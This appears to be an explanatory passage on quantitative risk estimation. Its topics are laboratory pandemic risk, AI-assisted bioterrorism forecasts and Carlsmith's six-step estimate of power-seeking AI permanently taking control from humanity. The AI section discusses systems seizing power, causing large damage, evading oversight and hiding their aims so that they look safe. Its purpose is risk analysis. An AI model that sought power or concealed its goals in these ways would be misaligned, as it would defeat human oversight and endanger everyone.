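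A parallel estimate uses data from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose staff had 3 accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work. For each full-time worker per year, that is about a 1% chance of infection, which gives a 0.05–0.6% chance of a pandemic.

### Where the factor of 40 million comes from

Ten people have access to Fouchier's laboratory, so his figures imply that the yearly risk of an infection spreading from the whole laboratory is between 2.5 × 10⁻¹² and 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The upper end is equivalent to one such infection every 33 billion years. The table breaks down the difference between his estimate and Lipsitch and Inglesby's by source.

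| Source of the difference | Lowers the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, and ten workers instead of an average of 34 | 14 |
| Cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 |
| Less virus shed | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| Adaptation to ferrets | 2 |

Three round numbers in Fouchier's estimate, 10, 100 and 100, multiply to 100,000. Fouchier acknowledges that nobody has measured how well each safety measure works, and calls his values conservative. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby call the 10 arbitrary and object to using a factor of 100 for an unknown effect. They estimate that drugs and vaccination together would cut an infected worker's infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8.

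Fouchier's range also leaves out his uncertainty about the safeguards. He gave each of his six adjustments a single value, so the range has a ratio width of 12, the same as the 5–60% he started from. If each adjustment had a ratio width of only 3, the range would have a ratio width of about 8,700.

The infection rate is another weak point. None of the infections in the American records involved a virus, and from this Fouchier infers a rate below 1 in 70,000. But observing no infections does not show that the rate is that low. As Lipsitch and Inglesby note, the 95% interval for zero events runs up to 3 divided by the number of observations. For 2,044 laboratory-years, this gives 0.15%, close to the 0.2% that Fouchier was trying to replace.

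The step from an infected worker to onward spread accounts for more of the gap than the infection itself, contributing a factor of 20,000 compared with 2,000. Klotz, another critic of the research, agrees with Fouchier, though, that the probability of escape "is the key challenge in this debate", according to NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015).

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the factors for successive safeguards is valid if each factor is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. Fouchier partly allows for this by considering how much virus a worker would shed after vaccination and drugs had failed to prevent infection. However, he assumes that the worker received the drugs and that the laboratory knew to impose a quarantine, both of which depend on somebody noticing the exposure.

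A modelling study that both sides cite put the chance of an infection going undetected at around 5–15%. Suppose that in those cases neither the quarantine nor the hundredfold reduction in shedding applies. In Fouchier's estimate, the two together cut the chance of spread by a factor of 10,000. With 5% of infections undetected, the average reduction is only 1/(0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05), or a factor of about 20, and with 15% undetected it is about 7. His estimate therefore rises by a factor of 500 to 1,500. Even a perfect quarantine would barely lower the revised estimate, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from undetected infections.

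An accident outside the laboratory would bypass almost all the safeguards. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless. If only 1% of their 0.2% infection rate came from accidents of this kind, and no safeguard worked in those cases, that route alone would have a yearly risk of 0.002 × 0.01 × 5–60%, or between 1 in a million and 12 in a million, which is 400,000 times Fouchier's total. The 1% is illustrative, but Fouchier's estimate can be right only if the true share is far smaller.

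Lipsitch and Inglesby also accuse Fouchier of double-counting the benefits of vaccination and treatment. Many workers in the American records were already vaccinated or received prompt treatment, so some of the recorded infections occurred despite those measures. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research*, reports the broader criticism that recent laboratory errors show a general failure of the procedures that Fouchier's calculations rely on.

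Their own estimate may be too high, because it applies a rate from many kinds of laboratory and pathogen to a laboratory with unusually strict controls. They accept that an impartial assessor should give some credit for those controls. Fouchier adds that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections, but this is weak evidence, since at a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year the chance of 100 laboratory-years without an infection is 82%.

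### One chain recomputed three ways

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has four steps: the chance of an infection, the chance that it spreads, the share of people infected and the share of those who die. Multiplying them together gives the probability that a randomly chosen person dies because of one year's work in one laboratory. Multiplying that probability by 7 billion people gives the expected deaths.

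They gave the infection rate a single value, as Hellman did for his crisis rate, but four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are consistent with a rate of about 0.05% to 0.5% a year. The table uses that range and keeps their other three ranges. The distributions are log-uniform because the fatality range covers nearly two orders of magnitude.

| Method | Mean deaths per laboratory-year | Range | Ratio width |
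|---|---|---|---|
| Ends multiplied | None | 420 to 4.8 million | 11,400 |
| Distributions, unrelated errors | 130,000 | 3,600 to 570,000 | 160 |
| Distributions, the three steps after infection share an error | 270,000 | 1,500 to 1.3 million | 890 |
| Distributions, all four steps share an error | 510,000 | 670 to 3.0 million | 4,500 |

Each of the last three ranges covers the middle 90% of its distribution. As in the running example, treating the errors as unrelated gives a much narrower range than multiplying the ends together. Here, its upper end is about an eighth of the strict upper end.

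The third row is more plausible, because all three steps after the infection depend on how well viruses adapted to ferrets are adapted to people, which is unknown. If they are poorly adapted, as Fouchier argues, the chance of spread, the share infected and the share who die would all be low, and if they are well adapted, all three could be high. The mean in this row is twice what it is with unrelated errors. The fourth row also ties the infection rate to these steps, which is less justified because the frequency of accidents has little to do with a virus's biology.

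The errors could also offset each other. Some biologists think that a virus becomes less lethal as it becomes more transmissible. If the chance of spread and the fatality rate were perfectly opposed, the mean would fall to about 62,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that this trade-off does not always hold, and that one group made H7N1 viruses transmissible between ferrets without making them less lethal.

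These means differ by a factor of about eight, which is small compared with the disagreement over the inputs. Undark, a science magazine, reports that some experts think existing data cannot produce reliable figures for this risk. Even if they are right, the chain shows which measurements would help. Knowing the infection rate exactly would reduce the ratio width in the second row from 160 to about 97, while knowing the fatality rate exactly would reduce it to 27.

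### Estimates of extinction

Most pandemics would leave survivors, so an estimate of extinction risk must also include the probability that a pandemic leaves none, for which there is no historical record. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the risk using three methods and warned that each estimate was a rough guess.

The first estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would.

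Millett and Snyder-Beattie's second method starts with an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific of a 0.002–0.1% yearly chance that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens would cause a pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷.

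The third method extrapolates from past violence using a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event less likely by a constant factor. For biological and chemical terrorism, the chance that an attack kills more than x people is roughly x^(−0.5), so about 14 in a million attacks would kill more than 5 billion. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack of that size ends in extinction, the yearly extinction risk is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 5 × 10⁻⁷.

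| Method | Extinction risk per century | Ratio width |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, natural to engineered pandemics | 0.05–2% | 40 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.00016–0.008% | 50 |
| Power law, war to terrorism | 0.005–0.014% | 2.8 |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest, partly because the methods cover different routes. The survey's lower figure isn't for engineered pandemics, and the other methods leave out whatever the conference participants feared beyond research accidents, terrorism and war. But the highest totals for those three routes add up to only 0.027%, and the survey's 2% is about 74 times that.

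The ranges for the individual methods are too narrow, particularly for the power law. Its 2.8 is the ratio between the estimates for two kinds of violence and includes no uncertainty about either estimate. Changing the exponent for terrorism from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the estimate about ninefold, because the calculation extends the pattern to attacks far larger than any on record. In the chain, the 1 in 10,000 is a single value that Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary". If it could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the chain's ratio width would be 500,000.

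They defend their low figures as conservative because the two calculations rely on historical data and ignore future technology, which they consider the main source of risk. This omission is a reason to think the total is higher, but it doesn't support any particular higher figure.

### Forecasts of AI-assisted outbreaks

More recent work examines how much AI might add to the risk. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people.

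| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders | 0.4% |

A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test must think AI has at most a 20% chance of passing, since 20% × 1.5% accounts for the whole 0.3%. Most participants expected AI to pass only after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

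By their own figures, many of the experts should then have raised their estimates several-fold. Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 people about a nearly identical event in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was again 0.3%. The second panel may have thought the test less informative, or may not have taken the result into account. People may also overstate how much a hypothetical result would change their estimates. The quartiles of the second panel's answers were 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold spread that is much larger than the fivefold effect of the test.

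In September 2026 the Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard on which several AI models each week forecast catastrophic risks, including biological ones. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately.

### Chained models of AI-assisted attacks

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 GovAI report, combines historical cases, expert judgement and base rates in a simple model of attacks by lone individuals. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of the practical side of an attack also found a significant effect, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates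 this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 2 million deaths per epidemic if the figure refers to the added risk. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a more formal method from SaferAI, an AI risk organisation. A panel gives a probability distribution for how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation multiplies the estimates across stages. The panel can check its judgements about cyberattacks against decades of incident records, but for biological attacks it has to reason mostly about events that have never happened.

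This makes shared errors more likely. If the same panel judges every stage and overrates how much practical skill an attack requires, it will underrate AI's help at each one. A simulation that samples each stage independently would then produce a range like the one in the second row of the laboratory table, when the third or fourth row would be closer to the truth.

### What a trial of novices can change

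Active Site, a non-profit, tested one of these steps directly. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or with AI models from summer 2025. After eight weeks, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group had completed all three core laboratory tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues report that the median forecaster had expected 12% and 27%, respectively.

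Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their answer. If all the risk came from novices using AI, a success rate of 5.2% instead of 27% should have cut a forecaster's estimate about fivefold. When asked hypothetical questions, forecasters gave an outbreak a median chance of 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded in a repeat of the trial, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These medians lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.2% for a success rate of zero. Most of the risk at a 5% success rate therefore seems to come from routes that don't depend on novices, which would explain why the estimates fell so little.

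The trial also leaves the novice step uncertain. The 5.2% is four people out of 77, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 13%. Suppose an analyst had previously given this step a range of 1–50%. Suppose also that the analyst's range for the yearly number of serious attempts spanned a factor of 100, and the range for the chance that a successful attempt starts an epidemic spanned a factor of 30. The trial would reduce the total ratio width from 150,000 to about 28,000 and lower the upper end to about a quarter of its previous value. Even if a trial measured the success rate exactly, the ratio width would still be 3,000.

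The result may be a poor estimate for the step in the chain. Active Site supplied all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, but the trial lasted only eight weeks, and an attacker could take longer. Newer models may help more, and the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. A result showing that AI helps a lot could also change the other steps. People who would never have attempted an attack might try if they thought AI made success likely, so the analyst would have to raise her range for the number of attempts as well.

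The forecasters' answers converged after the trial, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results. People often move towards a group's view, so the narrower spread probably overstates how much the forecasters learned from the trial.

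## Worked case: loss of control over AI

The most closely reviewed estimate of the probability of losing control over AI relies on judgement at every step. In contrast, estimates for nuclear war can use records of false alarms for their early steps, and estimates for laboratory accidents can use records of infections.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written in 2021 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith asks whether AI systems will permanently take control from humanity by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

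Carlsmith's six probabilities, listed in the table below, multiply to about 5%. Two depend heavily on "warning shots", smaller failures that might prompt people to act. He gives a 35% chance that unsafe systems won't cause a trillion dollars of damage even if companies are tempted to deploy them, partly because he expects many warnings first. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thinks a world that has suffered that much damage from AI is in serious trouble. But he gives only a 40% chance that the damage then grows into a permanent loss of control, because governments and companies might still respond.

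He also tried low and high values for every step. In a footnote, he reports totals from about 1% to about 40%, although in an online discussion he put the low end at 0.1%. The ratio width is either 40 or 400, compared with 161 for the running example. He adds in the footnote that drawing values from distributions gives a somewhat narrower range but misses some of the correlations between steps. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind.

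In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% without giving new figures for the steps. Even if he had become certain that the systems are coming (the first two steps), the product would be only 9.9%, so he must have raised a later step or his allowance for routes outside the chain.

### What the reviewers' ranges multiply to

Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews, and twelve reviewers' figures are public. Nine of them gave a probability for every step. A panel of superforecasters answered the same questions in 2023. The probability of each step in the table is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

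| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers | Nine, without the most sceptical | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 25–90% | 25–90% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20–90% | 50–90% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 0.1–80% | 15–80% | 58% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–90% | 10–90% | 25% |
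| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 0.5–95% | 20–95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 50–98% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.000001–54% | 0.02–54% | 0.2% |

Multiplying the ends of the nine reviewers' ranges gives a ratio width of about 43 million. Multiplying each reviewer's own six answers instead gives totals from 0.00002% to 44%, a ratio width of about 2 million. One reviewer, who gave 0.1% to the third step and 0.5% to the fifth, accounts for most of this width. Without that reviewer, multiplying the ends of the ranges gives a ratio width of 2,900, and the remaining reviewers' own totals run from 0.4% to 44%, a ratio width of 108.

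Recombining widens the range mainly because reviewers disagreed about where a disaster would be stopped. One gave the fourth step 10%, being optimistic that warning shots would prevent very damaging failures, but gave the fifth 90%. Another gave the fourth step 65% and the fifth 20%, expecting people to correct failures fairly easily. Multiplying the two steps gives similar results, 9% for the first reviewer and 13% for the second. Across the eight less sceptical reviewers, the two steps have a combined ratio width of 43 if we multiply the ends of the two steps' ranges, but only 9.5 if we keep each person's pair of answers together. An analyst using these reviews should therefore treat the fourth and fifth steps as one.

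The recombined upper end, 54%, is also lower than two reviewers' totals. One of them, who had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern, gave 65% overall, although their step probabilities multiply to 44%. The other condensed the chain into three steps and gave a total above 77%. So combining the highest answer to each question doesn't give an upper limit on what these reviewers believed.

The superforecasters' median estimate of the overall probability was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. The two can differ because a forecaster whose estimate is the median on one step may have an extreme estimate on another. Compared with Carlsmith, the superforecasters thought that the systems were more likely to arrive and that safe ones were more likely to be hard to build, but they were far more confident that people would contain the damage.

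Their 40% for the last step is partly an ethical judgement, as Carlsmith has pointed out, because it depends on whether a future run by AI systems could be good. Without that step, the gap between his product and theirs shrinks from a factor of 25 to a factor of 10. Estimates also depend on how the end state is defined. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates literal extinction from the collapse of civilisation and considers each pathway to catastrophe in turn. People who agree on how likely humans are to lose power could still give different probabilities for each of those outcomes.

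### One survey, four headline figures

In 2022 a health economist entered a competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 15% if advanced AI arrives. The economist surveyed 42 people from online forums where people often discuss AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's chain but assumed that advanced AI would arrive and added a step to exclude cases in which someone deliberately uses AI to destroy humanity, which left six steps.

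The economist then built 5,000 chains, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step of each chain. The analysis of the Fermi paradox had used the same method with published estimates. The table compares two averages of these chains with the same two averages of the respondents' own totals.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
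| Answers picked at random for each step | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%. The fund had said that a new estimate below 7% or above 35% would count as a major change to its view, so 1.6% would have qualified and 9.6% would not.

The choice of average affected the result much more than the random picking did. If nine chains give 1% and a tenth gives 90%, their arithmetic mean is 9.9%, and almost all of it comes from the tenth chain. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 2%, because it depends on the ratios between the odds, and nine of the ten are tiny. The survey showed the same pattern. Just over half of the chains came out below 3%, but about 5% came out at 50% or more, and those alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the arithmetic mean.

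The geometric mean is also very sensitive to how an analyst records answers near 0%. The economist changed answers of 0% to 1%, because a single zero would have made the geometric mean zero. If one respondent had answered 0% for a step and the economist had changed it to 0.1% rather than 1%, the geometric mean would have been about 5% lower, while the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed.

Picking answers at random lowered the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.6% because people who gave a high figure for one step tended to give high figures for others. Random picking breaks up those sets of answers, as in the example of the two forecasters who disagreed on every step. It should barely affect the geometric mean, because the geometric mean of a product is the product of the geometric means, however the answers are paired. The geometric mean still fell from 2.3% to 1.6%, probably because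 it was calculated from odds instead of probabilities and because some respondents skipped questions.

### The argument about betting odds

The competition had asked for probabilities that people would be willing to bet on, and a critic objected that the geometric mean does not give them. Suppose you win a bet only if two coins both land heads. The first is fair, and the second is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 2% of the time or one that does so 98% of the time. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, which would lead you to refuse the bet.

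The economist replied that there are reasonable arguments for both averages and that the essay was about the whole distribution. On this view, no single figure can convey the main finding that we probably live in a low-risk world but might live in a very high-risk one, so funders should plan separately for each and spend more on finding out which is real. The survey suggested that the most informative question was whether humanity could contain an AI system that was trying to take power. Self-described experts put the chance that we could not at about three in four, while other respondents put it at about even.

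The critic was right about the betting odds, because a catastrophe is a single trial, and the arithmetic mean is the right figure for betting on a single trial. The claim about low-risk worlds is also weaker than it sounds. Half of the 5,000 chains come out below 3%, but each chain is made by shuffling together different people's opinions, so this doesn't mean the world has a 50% chance of being safe.

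The economist's suggestion about research holds up better, though another part of the exchange raises a problem with it. Suppose a quarter of experts think safe AI is easy to build and the rest think it is hopeless. If they disagree about a fixed fact that nobody yet knows, safety work is wasted whether the task is easy or hopeless. But the experts may instead be picturing different futures, one in which a few careful companies build the systems and one in which anybody can. Work that makes the first future more likely could then be very valuable. The spread of answers is the same under both explanations, so a funder has to ask the experts for their reasons.

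The economist argued that most of the correlation between answers lay within the question of how hard alignment is, and that merging some steps to leave four gave similar results. This supports the shape of the distribution, but the drop from 17.3% to 9.6% shows that correlation had a large effect on the mean.

### Changing the structure of the chain

In a later essay, the economist argued that analysts had paid too much attention to the probabilities in Carlsmith's chain and too little to its structure. The chain gives the probability that every step happens, but it doesn't account for other events that might happen first. For example, people might find a reliable way to make AI safe before the catastrophe, or an unrelated disaster might happen before it.

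The economist modelled this as a race. Each simulation drew times for an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to the safety problem and an unrelated catastrophe, and recorded which came first. Allowing the order to vary lowered the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%. The model assumes that the solution arrives all at once and removes the whole risk, which the economist admits is unrealistic. Partial solutions would each leave some risk but could provide some protection earlier, so it isn't obvious whether this assumption makes the estimate too high or too low.

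This change lowered the estimate by a factor of about 1.5, whereas choosing a different average changed it by a factor of six. The race still keeps Carlsmith's assumption that many things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, which some critics reject. One of his reviewers argued that humanity's survival instead requires many things to go right.

### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, estimates the probability that AI destroys humanity by considering four ways we might survive. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If extremely powerful systems are built, their goals may keep them from destroying us, or we may be able to detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is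 the product of the four failure probabilities, each conditional on the earlier failures.

If each of the four has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25%. This is close to Carlsmith's 5%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because his covers the period to 2070 and the 6.25% covers the next few thousand years, as Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment*. If each chance of failure ranged from 30% to 70% instead, the probability of catastrophe would range from 0.8% to 24%.

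Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that 6.25% is too low even for someone with no idea how likely each failure is. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI that is itself safe. If alignment has failed (the systems' goals are dangerous), that method is no longer available. Suppose that half of the chance of successful oversight came from methods of this kind. Once alignment has failed, the chance that oversight works drops from 50% to 25%, and the total becomes

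0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%.

This is an increase of a half, not about a third as Grossi says. If another type of oversight depends on a successful ban, and the three types are equally likely, the total rises to 10.4%.

The oversight estimate in the formula was already conditional on alignment having failed, so someone who had really imagined that failure and still said 50% has no reason to change their answer. Grossi's argument is a good reason to doubt that people really imagine it, but his exact figures depend on how he divides the methods. With one method that needs safe AI and three that do not, all equally likely, the total would be 7.8%. Grossi acknowledges that the principle of treating unknown possibilities as equally likely is controversial.

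Grossi also distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Some of the uncertainty comes from survival stories that nobody has thought of. Adding a fifth layer called "anything else", with a 50% chance of failing, would halve the total to 3.1%. But if that layer contained four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the total would be 0.4%. He concludes that there is probably no sensible figure or range for the total, only a figure conditional on the unknown layer.

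Extra ways to survive cannot raise the probability that all of them fail, so 6.25% remains an upper limit if the four listed figures are right. If we add a fifth layer and know nothing about it, the range is 0 to 6.25%. The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is a lower limit, because his chain omits ways to fail.

Grossi's other kind of uncertainty concerns the consequences of our own choices. A frightening accident might lead governments to cut funding for AI research. Powerful systems might then arrive anyway, largely by improving themselves, and methods for controlling them would be out of date because research on control had stopped. Grossi compares this with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged the research that might have produced safer reactors. The four-layer model has a step for the ban failing but does not distinguish a ban that was tried from one that was never tried.

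A chain can include this interaction if the analyst splits the oversight step in two. Suppose half of the cases without a lasting ban follow a serious attempt at one, and oversight fails 80% of the time after such an attempt and 50% of the time otherwise. Oversight then fails 65% of the time on average, and the total is 8.1% instead of 6.25%. Thinking of the interaction in the first place is harder.

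### If the early steps happen

Events could settle the first two of Carlsmith's steps soonest. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) links his steps to narrower claims, such as that some systems will know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. The table shows how the estimates would change if the early steps happened and the figures for the later ones stayed the same.

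| Steps that have happened | Carlsmith | Eight reviewers' own totals | Ratio width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 0.4–44% | 108 |
| First | 7.9% | 1.4–57% | 42 |
| First two | 9.9% | 1.7–63% | 37 |
| First three | 25% | 6.3–84% | 13 |

Confirming the first two steps would nearly double Carlsmith's original figure, but the reviewers' estimates would still differ by a factor of 37. Estimates would change most for people who had doubted that the systems would arrive. A ninth reviewer, who gave the first step only 10% and did not answer the last question, would see their estimate rise from about 2% to 21%.

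Evidence on the third step would narrow the disagreement much more. That step concerns how difficult it is to build safe systems compared with unsafe ones that seem attractive. The evidence is harder to get, though, because an unsafe system that hid its aims would look like a safe one.

The figures for the later steps would probably need to change as well. Carlsmith gave the third step 40% partly because he thought fifty years was a long time to learn to control AI systems' objectives. If the first step happened early, researchers would have had less time to prepare, and the systems would have more years to cause a catastrophe before 2070. Dividing his 5.1% by 0.65 leaves out both effects, so the resulting 7.9% would probably be too low.

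## Using the final range in a decision

### Comparing two policies

Suppose an official can afford only one of two equally costly policies against the catastrophe in the running example. The first would cut the probability of step two by 20%, and the second would cut the probability of step five by 10%. The table shows the range for the probability of the catastrophe under each policy.

| Policy | Lower end | Upper end |
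|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.073% | 11.8% |
| Cut step two by 20% | 0.058% | 9.4% |
| Cut step five by 10% | 0.066% | 10.6% |

Although the last two ranges overlap almost completely, the first policy is better whatever the six probabilities are. Cutting one factor of a product by 20% cuts the whole product by 20%, so the first policy leaves 80% of the original risk, while the second leaves 90%. The difference is between 0.007 and 1.2 percentage points. An official who compared only the ranges might think that the estimate can't show which policy is better, because she could pair high step probabilities under one policy with low ones under the other, although both policies start from the same six probabilities.

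Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, calls the comparison of separate ranges interval dominance. A stricter rule, maximality, compares two acts under each distribution in the credal set and rejects an act if another has higher expected utility under all of them. In his example, a coin has a probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads but loses 0.3 on tails. Their expected payoffs range from 1.12 to 2.80 and from 0.93 to 2.78. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance keeps both bets. Maximality rejects the second because the first has a higher expected payoff at every probability in the range, though by only 0.02 at the top.

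Interval dominance is still useful as a first filter, since it never rejects an act that maximality would keep. Comparing ten policies takes 20 calculations under interval dominance and 90 under maximality.

The official can compare the policies because she knows the proportion by which each one cuts its step. If the first policy instead lowered step two by 10 percentage points and the second lowered step five by 7, the better policy would depend on those steps' unknown probabilities. With step two at 0.7 and step five at 0.3, the first policy would cut the total probability by 14% and the second by 23%. With those values reversed, the first would cut it by 33% and the second by 10%.

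The comparison also assumes that the policies don't change the probabilities of the other steps. If the first policy mainly prevents the mildest cases at step two, the remaining cases will be more likely to go on to step three. The first policy would lose its advantage if the probability of step three rose by more than an eighth, for example from 0.5 to 0.57.

### A safeguard worth buying above 1%

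Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a safeguard costing 1 unit would prevent it for certain. Buying the safeguard is worthwhile on average if the probability is above 1%, and the range of 0.073% to 11.8% includes values above and below that. The table shows the highest price at which the safeguard is worth buying under each decision rule.

| Rule | Highest price, in units | Buy at 1 unit? |
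|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | 11.8 | Yes |
| Half weight on the worst case, half on the best | 5.9 | Yes |
| 5% weight on the worst case, 95% on the best | 0.66 | No |
| Maximality | Anywhere from 0.07 to 11.8 | Either is allowed |
| One averaged probability, uniform distributions | 1.56 | Yes |
| One averaged probability, uniform over N in "1 in N" | 0.77 | No |

Maxmin expected utility ranks acts by their worst cases, so it selects the safeguard, which has a certain cost of 1, over an expected loss of 11.8 without it. A weighted average of the worst and best cases also selects the safeguard, unless the weight on the worst case is below about 8%. Evidence about the catastrophe can't determine which weight the official should use, because the weight describes her attitude to unknown odds.

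Maximality permits both acts because neither is better across the whole range. Buying is better by 10.8 units at the top and worse by 0.93 at the bottom. Permitting both acts differs from being indifferent between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a small improvement breaks a tie between two equally good options but need not settle a choice between incomparable ones. Here, cutting the price from 1 unit to 0.9 would still leave both acts permissible. Levi's rule of E-admissibility gives the same answer, as it always does when there are only two options.

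Someone who averages over second-order distributions gets a definite answer, but that answer depends on the shape of the distributions, as the last two rows of the table show. If the six steps share one unknown value, the mean rises to 2.9%, which more clearly favours buying.

With more than two options, maxmin can select one that doesn't have the highest expected payoff at any admissible probability. Troffaes offers a choice on the same coin between a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a certain 2.35. Maxmin selects the certain 2.35 because the bets' worst-case expected payoffs are 1.2 and 2.28. Yet at every admissible probability of heads, at least one of the bets has an expected payoff above 2.35. Choosing the first bet with probability 20% and the second with probability 80% gives an expected payoff of 2.40 however the coin lands,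 so someone willing to randomise can get a higher worst-case expected payoff than the certain 2.35.

### Compounded conservatism

The maxmin payment of 11.8 units assumes that all six steps are at 0.7 at once. Risk analysts call the effect of combining cautious inputs compounded conservatism. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) also calls it "creeping safety". If an analyst multiplies independent inputs that are each set at a high percentile, the result is at an even higher percentile of the product's distribution. The size of the increase depends partly on the number of inputs.

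In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised American regulators for using a high value for each factor when estimating cancer risks. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk. They describe a study of a dry-cleaning fluid that tried two plausible values for each of three factors. The highest resulting risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, and standard practice would have used the highest.

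They mainly object that the exaggeration varies from risk to risk, so it distorts priorities. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but the assessor overstates A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who restricts B may push people towards A.

Chains of different lengths create the same problem. Suppose a second, equally bad catastrophe requires two steps, each with a range of 0.12 to 0.28. The midpoints multiply to 4%, compared with 1.6% for the running example. But the upper end is only 7.8%, compared with 11.8%, because the uncertainty compounds over two steps instead of six. An official using maxmin who could prevent only one would choose the six-step catastrophe, although the other is about two and a half times as likely at the midpoints.

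Nichols and Zeckhauser want regulators to use the expected risk. In their example, one chemical has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and another has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The second is safer, since its expected risk is 1 in 20,000. They argue that risk aversion is irrelevant here because both chemicals have the same two possible outcomes for each person, getting cancer or not getting it.

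Someone averse to unknown odds can reply that the example supplies the 5%. If the evidence shows only that the second chemical's risk is between 0 and 1 in 1,000, no average can be calculated, and choosing the chemical with known odds resembles the common choice in Ellsberg's urn. Nichols and Zeckhauser would say that scientists should then estimate how likely each value is. The dispute is therefore about whether an analyst should assign these probabilities without evidence for them.

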